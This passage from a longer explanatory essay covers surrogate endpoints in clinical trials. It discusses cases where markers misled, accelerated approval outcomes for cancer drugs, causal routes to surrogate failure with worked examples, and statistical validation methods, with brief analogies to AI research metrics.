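Other cancer drugs improved the marker but did not lengthen life. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes associated with surrogate and final patient relevant outcomes* (Ciani, Buyse and colleagues, 2013) describes gefitinib, which the FDA approved for lung cancer in May 2003 because it shrank tumours. Two years later, trials had shown no significant survival benefit, and the agency restricted the drug to patients who were already taking it and whose doctors thought it was helping. According to the Institute for Progress'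 *Proxy Praxis* (2025), the FDA also approved bevacizumab for breast cancer based on progression-free survival, and the approval ended after later trials found no effect on survival. Patients on such drugs still bear the side effects and the cost, and may miss a better treatment, but this failure is much milder than the one in CAST.

### The surrogates that earned trust

HIV viral load, the amount of virus in a patient's blood, is a standard example of a surrogate that held up. Regulators accept a fall in viral load in place of evidence that a drug prevents AIDS, which can take years to develop. Researchers could test this substitution in the 1990s because trials of the early drugs still counted AIDS cases and deaths. Drug combinations that lowered viral load further also kept more patients alive and free of AIDS. The surrogate worked partly because it measures the virus that causes the disease.

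Blood pressure is the surrogate with the longest record. The trials that Adler and colleagues pooled cover several classes of drug that lower it in different ways. Diuretics make the kidneys pass more salt and water, calcium-channel blockers relax the artery walls, and ACE inhibitors reduce a hormone that narrows the arteries. Each class also has its own side effects, so if only diuretics had prevented strokes, the benefit might have come from something else they do. But all the classes prevented strokes, and they have little in common besides lowering blood pressure. The fall in pressure is therefore the most plausible explanation, and a new drug that lowers it has a good chance of preventing strokes too.

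A newer surrogate for kidney failure is how quickly the kidneys' estimated rate of filtering blood declines. *From Survival to Significance*, Duke Clinical Research Institute's summary of an expert meeting in October 2025, reports a very strong association between treatments' effects on this decline and their effects on kidney failure, consistent across populations and treatments.

Researchers came to trust these surrogates through repeated trials that measured both the marker and the outcome, ideally with treatments that worked in different ways. A surrogate that is reliable in one disease may not be in another. The Institute for Progress notes that progression-free survival predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer. A trusted surrogate can also fail for a new drug, as LDL did for torcetrapib.

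Sometimes new evidence restores confidence in a surrogate. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* describes blood pressure, and pressure inside the eye in glaucoma, as well-established markers, but reports considerable doubts about bone density and glycated haemoglobin. Fluoride and ACCORD help explain those doubts. Yet on 19 December 2025 the FDA formally qualified bone density as a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis trials, after researchers assembled evidence from many trials of other treatments. Fluoride's failure is still a good reason to be careful with any new drug that builds bone in an unusual way.

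### How large is the bias across many trials?

A list of failures and successes cannot show how often surrogates mislead, because people write about the striking cases. Ciani and colleagues sampled more systematically, collecting the randomised trials that six leading medical journals published in 2005 and 2006. Of the 511 eligible trials, 27% had a surrogate as their main outcome. They then compared 84 of these surrogate trials with 101 trials that measured something patients care about directly, matching them on medical field, patient population, journal and year.

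The surrogate trials reported larger effects. Ciani and colleagues compared results using odds ratios, where 1 means no effect and lower numbers favour the treatment. The average was 0.51 in the surrogate trials and 0.76 in the others, making the effect about 47% larger in the surrogate trials (95% confidence interval 7% to 101%). The new treatment was also favoured in 62% of the surrogate trials, compared with 37% of the others.

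Part of this gap may come from other differences between the trials. Those using surrogates were half the size of the others (a median of 371 participants against 741) and more often took place at a single hospital. When Ciani and colleagues also adjusted for single-hospital trials, the excess fell to 28% and was no longer statistically significant. The two sets of trials also tested different treatments, so we can't tell from this comparison whether any particular drug that improved a surrogate later helped patients less than expected.

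A larger effect on the marker than on the clinical outcome need not be misleading. A drug can lower almost everyone's blood pressure and prevent only a fraction of strokes, but blood pressure is still a good surrogate because researchers know roughly how many strokes a given reduction prevents. Readers go wrong when they take the size of the change in the marker as the size of the benefit. Many of the trial reports did little to prevent this mistake, as only 36 of the 84 surrogate trials explicitly identified the outcome as a surrogate and only 28 gave criteria or references for its validity.

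Ciani and colleagues also left out trials that had ended early. This is reasonable for a study of effect sizes, but it excludes trials like ILLUMINATE, which the investigators stopped because patients were dying. Ciani and colleagues describe complete failures of surrogates as relatively rare, which may well be right, but they can't establish that from this sample.

A better test would follow the same drugs from a surrogate trial to a later trial of patient outcomes. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* attempted this for drugs that the FDA had approved based on surrogates. The original trials again showed larger effects, but the comparison included only three later trials with outcomes that matter to patients, and such trials seldom tested the same drug against the same alternative. Most of the drugs had no trial that could answer the question.

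The evidence on the surrogates themselves is similarly thin. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogate markers used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, no published analysis had pooled trials to compare effects on the marker with effects on patients. Of the other 15, only three showed consistently strong associations. In cancer, the Federation of American Scientists mentions a review of 15 validation studies by the FDA, of which one found a strong correlation with overall survival. An untested surrogate may still be a good one, so these figures are not a failure rate, but they do mean that many surrogates are trusted much more than the evidence justifies.

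### Accelerated approval and its confirmatory trials

The closest thing to a failure rate for surrogates comes from cancer drugs, because an American rule requires companies to check whether some drugs approved on a surrogate actually help patients. For ordinary approval, the FDA wants evidence that a drug helps patients or that it changes a surrogate the agency already considers validated. In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, the FDA added a faster route called accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious conditions lacking good treatments. The drug need only change a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, but the company must run a confirmatory trial after the drug goes on sale. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds, and can withdraw it if the trial fails or the company never completes it.

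Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) note in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* that the studies supporting approval tend to be small and often have no control group. More than 80% of accelerated approvals between 2010 and 2020 were for cancer drugs.

Three studies have traced what became of cancer drugs given accelerated approval. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined whether the drugs ultimately helped patients. The American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) gives the regulatory outcomes from that study. Naci and colleagues examined a later and larger set, and *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* goes back to the start of the programme. All three studies count indications, meaning uses of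 a drug for a particular disease, so one drug can appear several times.

| | Liu and colleagues | Naci and colleagues | *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of approval | 2013–2017 | 2012–2020 | 1992–2022 |
| Indications | 46 | 90 | 166 |
| Converted to regular approval | 63% | 57% | 61% |
| Withdrawn | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Still unresolved | 15% | 26% | 20% |

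About three indications ended in regular approval for each one that ended in withdrawal, but conversion to regular approval does not always mean that patients lived longer or felt better. Liu and colleagues found that 29 of 48 conversions relied on surrogate measures, so companies had often confirmed one surrogate with another. Naci and colleagues studied 51 conversions and found evidence of longer survival for 25.

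A stricter count includes only benefits to patients. After more than five years, 19 of Liu and colleagues' 46 indications had failed to improve survival or quality of life in confirmatory trials and 7 still had no results, which leaves 20 that had shown a benefit. Naci and colleagues, who counted only survival, found a benefit for 27 of 90 indications, none for 30, and no answer for 33. Excluding the unanswered cases, the success rates are 20 of 39 and 27 of 57, or about half. The two studies cover many of the same drugs, so they are not independent.

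A trial that fails to show a survival benefit does not prove that there is none. It may be too small or too short to detect one, and patients in the control group often switch to the new drug once their cancer progresses, which narrows the difference between the groups. But the cases where the effect on survival is still unknown could easily turn out worse than the rest, because a company with good survival data has every reason to publish it.

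Drugs that shorten life seem to be much less common than drugs that do not lengthen it. In Naci and colleagues' model, drugs shortened patients' lives in 4 of the 90 indications. Some of those four may be due to chance, because the model used the best available survival estimate for each drug whether or not it was statistically significant. It also assumed no gain or loss where survival data were missing. A reasonable guess is that a few per cent of this group of drugs shorten life. That figure can't be applied to every surrogate, because these patients had serious cancers and the FDA had accepted markers that were only reasonably likely to predict benefit.

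Naci and colleagues estimate that 178,708 people on Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for people over 65, received drugs early through this route and gained 76,164 years of life in total, or about five months each on average. The benefits were very uneven, with three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, accounting for 68% of the gain. The extra cost was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that American analysts usually consider good value.

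Ineffective drugs can stay provisionally approved for longer than effective ones, whose confirmatory trials often succeed quickly. Once a trial succeeds, patients could have had the drug under regular approval anyway. Naci and colleagues found that breast cancer indications with a survival benefit took an average of 16.3 months to reach a decision, compared with 36.4 months for those without one. Most of the early use in breast cancer was therefore of drugs that did not prolong life.

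The FDA now withdraws drugs faster. AACR reports that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years between 2013 and 2017, although the time to convert to regular approval rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years. Congress has since given the agency more authority over companies that miss their commitments and a simpler procedure for withdrawing their drugs, according to Medical Xpress (2024). Even so, 19 of Liu and colleagues' 46 indications showed no benefit and only about 10 were withdrawn, so at least nine remained approved without evidence that they helped patients live longer or better.

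### Should regulators rely on surrogates more?

The argument over surrogates intensified in 2021, when the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, but several large trials of other treatments had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow mental decline. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the FDA's own statisticians found no link in the drug's main trials between the change in amyloid and how patients fared. Three members of the advisory committee resigned in protest. Medicare restricted coverage of the drug, listed at $56,000 a year, and it later left the market.

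Lenzer and Brownlee, in *Should regulatory authorities approve drugs based on surrogate endpoints?*, see aducanumab as part of a pattern. They argue that surrogates don't guarantee a benefit to patients, and that researchers should use them only as a last resort. Eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, also supports their argument. The FDA approved it in 2016, against the advice of its scientific staff, because a small trial showed a slight increase in a muscle protein. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the agency then approved three similar drugs on the same marker, and that no completed study had confirmed a benefit from any of them.

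The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that wants cheaper and faster trials, argues for wider use of properly validated surrogates. It calls aducanumab an unusually egregious case and also criticises weak surrogates in cancer. Its main argument is that companies avoid developing drugs for diseases in which patients survive for a long time. A patent starts running long before a drug goes on sale, so every extra year of trials leaves less time to earn back the cost. The institute cites a 2015 study of private spending on cancer research, which found that companies invested 112% more in blood cancers, where 92% of approvals relied on short-term surrogates, than in solid tumours, where 53% did. The study also estimated that bringing drugs to market a year sooner would raise investment by 7 to 23%.

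Those figures support the claim that quicker endpoints attract investment, though the two groups of cancers also differ in other ways that might attract or deter companies. The figures are less useful for judging whether patients benefit, since companies can invest in drugs that change only the marker, and BELLINI was also a blood-cancer trial.

The case for surrogates is stronger in prevention. If healthy people take a treatment to avoid a disease in old age, a trial of it could last for decades, and the experts at the Duke meeting considered such trials unworkable for many preventive treatments. Lenzer and Brownlee's "last resort" might cover these cases. The practical disagreement is then about diseases for which a long trial is possible but expensive. The record of accelerated approval is a reason for caution there, because about half of the cancer indications with follow-up results showed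 no benefit, and the promised trials often came late or measured another surrogate.

Both camps would gain from better evidence about the markers, but drug companies have little reason to pay for it. A company that already sells a drug risks finding out that the drug's surrogate is worthless, and if it validates a new surrogate, its competitors can use the result for free. The Federation of American Scientists therefore wants federal agencies to fund the work. It also wants the FDA to publish the evidence behind the more than 200 surrogates on its official list, review them every year, and drop those that fail. The list doesn't currently show how strong the evidence is, and drug developers treat everything on it as acceptable.

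US practice in 2026 is still uneven. There is a formal programme for qualifying surrogates, but qualifying bone density took from 2013 to December 2025, even though researchers already had decades of trial data. The Institute for Progress counted only four other surrogates going through the programme. Older surrogates stay in use with little review. The Duke institute points out that the FDA accepts decline in kidney filtration only in selected studies or settings despite the strong evidence for it, while cancer researchers widely use progression-free survival despite its often weak link to overall survival. The institute also found no clear path for a "reasonably likely" surrogate to become a validated one.

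In myeloma, the FDA now lets companies seek accelerated approval based on a still earlier measurement, a reduction in minimal residual disease, which is the small number of cancer cells that sensitive tests can find after treatment. Venetoclax also did well on this measure in BELLINI. AACR's *Looking Beyond Overall Survival*, which reports on a workshop held with the FDA, quotes the agency's Nicole Gormley on the risk of approving an ineffective or harmful drug this way. Citing BELLINI, she urged researchers to keep recording deaths even when a trial's main endpoint is an earlier one than survival.

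## Why can a marker that predicts the outcome fail when it is treated?

Doctors who treat a marker assume that changing it will change the outcome and that the treatment has no other effects that matter. Either assumption can be false even when the marker predicts the outcome accurately.

*Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) gives four causal explanations for why a marker that predicts the outcome can fail when it is treated. In the diagrams below, an arrow means one thing changes another.

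### Four routes to failure

The marker may not be on the path from the disease to the outcome:

treatment → marker ← disease → outcome

A marker can fail when the disease changes it and separately harms the patient, because a treatment that acts only on the marker leaves the harm as it was. Something similar may explain why complete responses in breast cancer predicted how patients would do but not how well treatments worked. Buyse and colleagues point out that low-risk patients tend to do well on both the marker and survival, which links the two even if a treatment's effects on them are unrelated. In research, earlier models might have scored well on a benchmark because they were more capable, while a new idea raises the score only by teaching a model the expected answer format.

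A disease can also do its damage along several paths, of which the treatment affects only the one that runs through the marker:

treatment → marker → outcome ← other paths ← disease

A drug that lowers blood pressure does nothing about cholesterol, which also causes heart attacks. In such cases, the marker usually shows the right direction of the effect but can make the benefit look too large. Similarly, an idea that stops a coding model from making syntax errors will raise the model's score on a test of whether programs run, but users will still get programs that do the wrong thing.

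Sometimes the benefit bypasses the marker:

treatment → another path → outcome ← marker ← disease

The diabetes drug Jardiance is probably an example. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) recount in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* that the FDA approved it because it lowered blood glucose, and that results two years later showed it also reduced cardiovascular deaths. Lower glucose is unlikely to explain much of that reduction, because doctors in the ACCORD trial lowered glucose intensively and cardiovascular deaths did not fall. A researcher who judged such a drug by glucose alone would underrate it. Similarly, if a training method made a model more reliable on long tasks, a reward based on short questions would not measure the improvement.

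The most dangerous route is an off-target effect, in which the treatment improves the marker but also harms the patient in some other way:

outcome ← marker ← treatment → off-target effect → outcome

Hormone replacement therapy with oestrogen and progestin increased cardiac events in a randomised trial, although doctors had long assumed that it would protect women after menopause. The therapy lowers cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol generally have less heart disease. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (Baker and Kramer, 2003) suggests that the therapy also made blood in the coronary arteries more likely to clot. Statins lower cholesterol too, but they reduce cardiovascular events and deaths. A research idea can similarly have an off-target effect. For example, it might speed up training but make the finished model more likely to reveal private data, which the loss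 does not measure.

Buyse and colleagues add a further route, which they consider arguably the most important, and it depends on what doctors do when they see the marker:

treatment → marker → change of treatment → outcome

If a breast cancer patient still has tumour tissue after the first round of drugs, her doctor may prescribe stronger ones after surgery. If those work, she does as well as patients who had a complete response, and the difference in outcome between the original treatments shrinks. Later treatment may also have weakened progression-free survival as a surrogate in advanced colorectal cancer. In 10 trials with 1,744 patients, from a time when doctors had few drugs to offer after the cancer progressed, the trial-level R² was 0.98. A later analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients found an R² of 0.46. In research the bias is probably in the opposite direction, because laboratories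 give more computing power and attention to ideas that score well early, which helps those ideas succeed and makes the early score look more predictive than it is.

### A drug that suppresses extra beats and doubles the deaths

An invented example, modelled loosely on the drugs in CAST, shows how an off-target effect can overwhelm a real benefit. Without treatment, 30% of patients have few extra heartbeats and a 1% risk of death, while the other 70% have many and a 4% risk. The overall risk is

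0.30 × 1% + 0.70 × 4% = 3.1%

A new drug suppresses extra beats so well that 90% of patients now have few. A researcher who knows only the marker and the old risks would predict

0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 4% = 1.3%

The drug seems to prevent more than half of the deaths. But it also adds 5 percentage points to everyone's risk, through some effect that a heart-rhythm recording does not pick up. The risks in the two groups are therefore 6% and 9%, and the true figure is

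0.90 × 6% + 0.10 × 9% = 6.3%

| Per 1,000 patients | Deaths among those with few extra beats | Deaths among those with many | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 3 of 300 | 28 of 700 | 31 |
| Treated, as the marker predicts | 9 of 900 | 4 of 100 | 13 |
| Treated, in fact | 54 of 900 | 9 of 100 | 63 |

Suppressing the extra beats does help in this example. It lowers the risk of death from 4% to 1% for 600 patients, which prevents 18 deaths, but the drug's off-target effect causes 50. If that effect added 1.8 percentage points of risk instead of 5, the drug would cause as many deaths as it prevented. Below that, it would save lives, though fewer than predicted. A higher dose would not solve the problem, because no improvement in the marker could make up for the 50 deaths. Even suppressing the extra beats in every patient would prevent only 21.

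Suppose a doctor checks whether the marker still predicts death in patients on the drug. Of those with few extra beats, 6% die, compared with 9% of those who still have many. The gap is 3 percentage points, the same as without treatment, so the check seems to confirm that suppressing extra beats protects patients. She could discover the harm only by comparing treated and untreated patients. Among patients with few extra beats, 6% die with treatment and 1% without it, and among those with many, 9% die with treatment and 4% without it.

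A marker can fail when it is treated even if it predicts the outcome perfectly within each group. Baker and Kramer imagined a trial in which plotting the outcome against the marker gave one straight line for treated patients and another for untreated patients, with every patient exactly on their group's line. If the line is steeper for treated patients, the treatment can lower the average marker and still raise the average of the harmful outcome.

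They used adenomas, growths in the bowel that sometimes turn into cancer, to explain why the lines might differ. Randomised trials had found that aspirin reduced the number of people with adenomas, but only some adenomas are dangerous. A drug that removed only harmless ones would leave the cancer rate unchanged, even if every bowel cancer began as an adenoma. If the drug also made the remaining adenomas more likely to turn cancerous, there would be fewer adenomas but more cancers.

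### When scars cause both the beats and the deaths

Now suppose that the drug has no side effects and the extra beats are harmless. A heart attack leaves scarred tissue, and suppose these scars cause both the extra beats and the deaths. The 70% of patients who have large scars have many extra beats and a 4% risk of death, while the other 30% have few extra beats and a 1% risk. Before treatment, the figures are the same as in the first example.

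The drug again leaves 90% of patients with few extra beats, and the marker again predicts that 1.3% will die. But the scars are still there, so 3.1% die, the same as without the drug. The group with few extra beats now contains 300 low-risk patients and 600 whose scars are still as dangerous as before. Of these 900 patients, 27 (3%) die, compared with 4% of those whose extra beats the drug did not suppress. The marker still correlates with death among treated patients, though less strongly than before.

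Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, explain why randomisation does not remove this problem. Assigning the drug by chance makes the treated and untreated groups comparable, but patients with many extra beats may still differ from those with few, because the beats are not assigned by chance. Researchers often construct a surrogate by fitting a formula that predicts the outcome from early measurements. This works if the treatment affects the outcome only through those measurements and nothing else causes both the measurements and the outcome. Here the scars cause both, so the formula would wrongly count their damage as an effect of the beats.

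The two examples call for different remedies. If the problem is an off-target effect, a drug without that effect that suppressed the beats equally well would save 18 lives per 1,000 patients. If the problem is scarring, no drug that acts only on the beats will save anyone, and researchers need a different target. The excess deaths in CAST showed that the drugs did harm, but not whether suppressing extra beats would have helped on its own.

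### The surrogate paradox and what excludes it

The drug with the off-target effect is an example of the surrogate paradox, which Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. In this paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate causes a better outcome, yet the treatment leaves patients worse off. Many later papers use a looser definition, which requires only that a better surrogate be associated with a better outcome. Chen and colleagues showed that the paradox could occur even with surrogates that met the stricter statistical definitions then in use. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) also includes the reverse case, in which a treatment worsens a beneficial marker but improves the outcome.

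The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele showed in 2013 that even when a surrogate and an outcome are positively associated, a treatment may not move both in the same direction. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions he suggested asking about any surrogate: whether the treatment might harm patients by a route that bypasses the surrogate, whether something else might cause both the surrogate and the outcome, and whether the treatment might change the surrogate in some people but affect the outcome in others.

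A marker can also fail when a treatment moves it in different directions in different patients. Extra heartbeats might be harmless in most patients but often fatal in a few with an inherited weakness. A drug that suppressed extra beats in most patients but provoked them in those few could lower the average number and still increase deaths, even though its only effect was to change the number of extra beats.

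Statisticians have also worked out conditions that rule the paradox out. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives a compact set. Write S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome, with higher values better for both, and use 1 for treated patients and 0 for untreated ones. The paradox can't occur if all of the following hold for every value of s and y:

- P(Y > y | S = s) rises with s in both groups, so patients with better readings have a better chance of a good outcome.
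- P(S₁ > s) ≥ P(S₀ > s), so the treatment shifts the whole range of readings upwards, and not just the average.
- P(Y₁ > y | S₁ = s) ≥ P(Y₀ > y | S₀ = s), so treated patients do at least as well as untreated patients with the same reading.

The proof takes two steps. In the first, the untreated group gets the treated group's readings but keeps its own chance of a good outcome at each reading. The readings have improved, and better readings go with better outcomes, so the group cannot do worse overall. In the second, the treated group's chances at each reading replace the untreated group's. They are at least as good, so the overall result again cannot get worse. The group now has both the readings and the outcomes of treated patients.

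The drug with the off-target effect meets the requirements on correlation and on the shift in readings, but it fails the comparison at equal readings. Among patients with few beats, 6% of those treated die, compared with 1% of those untreated. The drug in the scar example fails the same comparison, at 3% against 1%, but it harms nobody. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary for ruling out the paradox, and the failure of one means only that the paradox is possible.

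Hsiao and colleagues note that researchers can check these conditions only in a study that recorded the final outcome, but use a surrogate because the new study will not record it. Researchers must then assume that the relation between surrogate and outcome stays the same in the new study. Hsiao and colleagues instead ask how far that relation would have to shift before the treatment's predicted benefit became harm. If a slight shift is enough, the surrogate is a poor basis for a decision, even if it performed well before.

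A correct average can hide harm to some patients. No researcher can observe the same person both with and without a treatment, so the data can't fully show whose marker improved while their health got worse. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore assume the least favourable relation between how patients would fare with and without the treatment, within limits the researcher sets. If the data can't rule out that the marker and the outcome move in opposite directions, their method gives the marker little or no weight. As a result, the method predicts less well when the marker is sound.

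### Does knowing the mechanism protect against error?

Knowing how a disease causes harm greatly helps in predicting whether treating a marker will work. If researchers could prove that extra heartbeats themselves trigger fatal rhythms, they could rule out the explanation that heart scars cause all the deaths.

*The use of mechanistic reasoning in assessing coronavirus interventions* describes what strong evidence for a mechanism looks like. Ideally, researchers demonstrate the mechanism in several relevant cell types and a range of species. They show that strengthening it and blocking it each have a measurable effect, using different genetic changes and drugs, at concentrations that could plausibly occur in a living body. This variety is valuable for the same reason as the variety of blood-pressure drug classes.

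All of this is evidence that one path leads from the treatment to the outcome. To predict the outcome safely, a researcher also needs to know that no other important path connects them, and experiments on the known path can't establish that. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* argues that finding all the relevant mechanisms is far harder than people often presume, and that researchers who correctly identify some often miss others.

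One reply is that many failed predictions never had proper evidence behind them. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* distinguishes reasoning based on evidence of a mechanism from reasoning based on a psychologically compelling story about one. This is a fair defence of mechanistic reasoning in general, but hormone replacement therapy is a difficult case for it. The therapy did lower cholesterol, and the statin trials are good evidence that lowering cholesterol can prevent heart disease. Each step in the argument was sound, but the conclusion that the therapy would prevent heart disease was wrong because the therapy also did something else. Better evidence about cholesterol would have made doctors more confident in that conclusion without revealing the error.

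Researchers can also be wrong about how a drug works. *Breakthroughs in Medicinal Chemistry* describes a study of several cancer drugs that were already in clinical trials. The researchers used CRISPR gene editing and found that cancer cells could grow without some of the proteins the drugs were supposed to attack. Some of the drugs did work against cancer cells, but through unintended effects. One of them, OTS964, turned out to act on the protein CDK11 rather than its reported target, PBK. Developers who don't know what a drug acts on can hardly predict its side effects.

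Mechanisms are more reliable as a guide to what else to measure. A researcher who knows that a drug affects hormones as well as cholesterol can record blood pressure and potassium from the start, and one who knows that a training method makes a model memorise more of its data can test whether the model reveals private information. Such checks catch only harms that someone has thought of. A randomised comparison of final outcomes, if it is large enough and lasts long enough for harms to appear, also captures unknown ones because it measures the combined effect of everything the treatment does.

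Researchers may also understand one treatment's mechanism well and still learn little from it about the next treatment. Baker and Kramer consider it particularly hazardous to use a marker established for one class of drugs to judge another, since the new class may act through different pathways. The same caution applies to idea generators, which people build hoping they will propose methods that work differently from existing ones.

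## How can a surrogate be validated?

To validate a surrogate, researchers need data on both the surrogate and the final outcome. Statisticians have proposed several methods. The oldest, from 1989, sets a standard that few markers could meet. Later methods require only a useful prediction but need results from many trials. Regulators often accept surrogates that have passed none of these tests.

### Prentice's criterion

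A perfect surrogate would let researchers find out whether a treatment affects the outcome without measuring the outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, defined a surrogate as a measure for which a test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the outcome.

To make the definition usable, Prentice required that once a researcher knows a patient's surrogate reading, the treatment tells them nothing more about the outcome. Write S for the surrogate, Z for the treatment, and Y = 1 if the patient has the outcome, such as a death. The criterion is then

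P(Y = 1 | S, Z) = P(Y = 1 | S)

In other words, treated and untreated patients with the same reading must have the same risk. The surrogate must also predict the outcome.

The criterion works because the risk in each treatment group is an average of the risks at each reading, weighted by how many patients have that reading:

P(Y = 1 | Z) = Σ P(Y = 1 | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z)

If the criterion holds, the treatment can't change the risk at a given reading, so a treatment that doesn't change the readings can't affect the outcome. Concluding that a treatment that does change the readings also affects the outcome takes one more assumption, because the changes could raise some patients' risk as much as they lower others'.

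The invented heart drug clearly fails, because it adds 5 percentage points of risk at every reading.

Prentice used breast cancer screening to show how hard the criterion is to satisfy. Screening takes many years to change the number of deaths, so researchers hoped to count advanced cancers instead. They would have to define "advanced" broadly enough that women without such a cancer had almost no risk of dying of the disease, yet narrowly enough that women with one had the same risk whether or not they had been screened.

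Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogate endpoints. In one large trial, researchers had changed patients' blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without producing the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. Prentice suggested that the benefit of lowering a risk factor may take a long time to appear and may never fully make up for earlier damage. If so, someone whose blood pressure has only recently fallen is at higher risk than someone with the same reading who never had high blood pressure.

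Researchers also can't confirm that a marker meets the criterion. They usually adjust for the surrogate and check whether a significant difference between the treatment groups remains. But *Statistical validation of intermediate endpoints for chronic diseases* (Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin, 1992) points out that a non-significant difference doesn't prove that there is no difference. Small trials rarely find significant differences, so a marker passes more easily when researchers have less data.

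A good marker can also fail the check because it is hard to measure reliably. Cholesterol varies a lot within the same person, so a single measurement poorly reflects how a drug changed it over several years. Adjusting for that measurement removes only part of the drug's effect, and the rest appears not to have come from the change in cholesterol.

### The proportion of the effect explained

Instead of a pass or fail, Freedman and colleagues proposed estimating how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for:

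proportion explained = 1 − (adjusted effect ÷ unadjusted effect)

The unadjusted effect is the difference in outcome between the treatment groups. The adjusted effect is the difference that remains between patients in different groups who have the same surrogate reading. If no difference remains, the proportion of the effect explained by the surrogate is 1.

They tried this on a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol. Over an average of 7.4 years, 8.8% of the men on placebo had a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 6.9% of those on the drug. The drug's effect was −0.26 on the log-odds scale. After they adjusted for cholesterol one year into the trial, it was −0.13, so cholesterol seemed to explain half of the benefit. But the 95% confidence interval for the proportion explained ran from 0.07 to 5.91. The remaining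 effect was not statistically significant, so cholesterol had passed Prentice's test even though the best estimate was that half the benefit came from something else.

The interval was so wide because the drug's effect was only about twice its standard error. Freedman and colleagues calculated that, even if a surrogate explains all of a treatment's effect, researchers need an effect at least four times its standard error to have a good chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least half of it. Few prevention trials find an effect that large relative to its standard error.

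A bigger trial would not solve the other problem, which is that the "proportion" is not really a proportion. The invented heart drug raises the risk of death from 3.1% to 6.3%, an unadjusted effect of +3.2 points. Among patients with the same number of extra beats, it raises the risk by 5 points. The proportion explained is therefore

1 − (5 ÷ 3.2) ≈ −0.56

A marker cannot meaningfully explain minus 56% of an effect. The number is negative because the drug's off-target harm is larger than its benefit through the marker. If the drug added only 0.5 points of off-target risk, it would lower the overall risk by 1.3 points and the proportion would be 1 + (0.5 ÷ 1.3), or about 1.38. This figure is above 1 because of the hidden harm, but a researcher might take it as a sign of an excellent surrogate. With an off-target risk of 1.8 points, the overall effect would be zero and the proportion would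 be undefined.

Such values occur in real data. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, examined trials that added a third drug to a two-drug treatment for advanced ovarian cancer. They used the time until the cancer progressed as a surrogate for survival, and in the two larger trials the proportion explained was 1.34. The added drug seemed to lengthen survival before adjustment for progression and to shorten it slightly afterward. This reversal could easily be due to chance, because the confidence interval for the proportion ran from 0.73 to 1.95.

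*Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials* (Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues, 2002) shows that the proportion combines the correlation between surrogate and outcome among patients, the ratio of the treatment's effects on the two, and the ratio of their variances. Because it depends on the variances, researchers could change the proportion just by measuring the surrogate more precisely.

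### Comparing effects across trials

A single trial gives one effect on the surrogate and one on the outcome, which is a single point on a graph. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues therefore proposed collecting many trials and working in two stages. In the first stage, researchers estimate two numbers for each trial i: the treatment's effect on the surrogate, αᵢ, and its effect on the outcome, βᵢ. In the second, they fit a line through these pairs:

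βᵢ = θ₀ + θ₁αᵢ + error

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in βᵢ that the line accounts for. If it is close to 1, researchers can measure a new treatment's effect on the surrogate and use the line to predict its effect on the outcome. If it is close to 0, the surrogate is useless for that purpose.

The same data give an individual-level R², the squared correlation between surrogate and outcome among patients after adjustment for their treatment and trial. It indicates whether a doctor can use the surrogate to predict a patient's outcome. In the two larger ovarian cancer trials the correlation was 0.94, so patients whose cancer took longer to progress almost always lived longer. This correlation alone does not show that a drug that delays progression will lengthen life. In the breast cancer trials described earlier, the association was strong among patients but almost absent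 between treatment effects.

The main difficulty is finding enough trials. The ovarian cancer data came from only four trials, too few to fit a useful line. The researchers therefore split the two larger trials by treatment centre, which gave them 50 units of 2 to 274 patients each. But all of these units compare the same two treatments, so they provide little evidence of how well the surrogate would work for a different drug.

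A trial-level R² is also hard to turn into a decision. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed a more practical measure, the smallest effect on the surrogate that would let researchers predict some benefit to patients. To find it, they draw a prediction interval around the fitted line, showing where a new trial's result would probably fall, and look for the point where the interval excludes zero.

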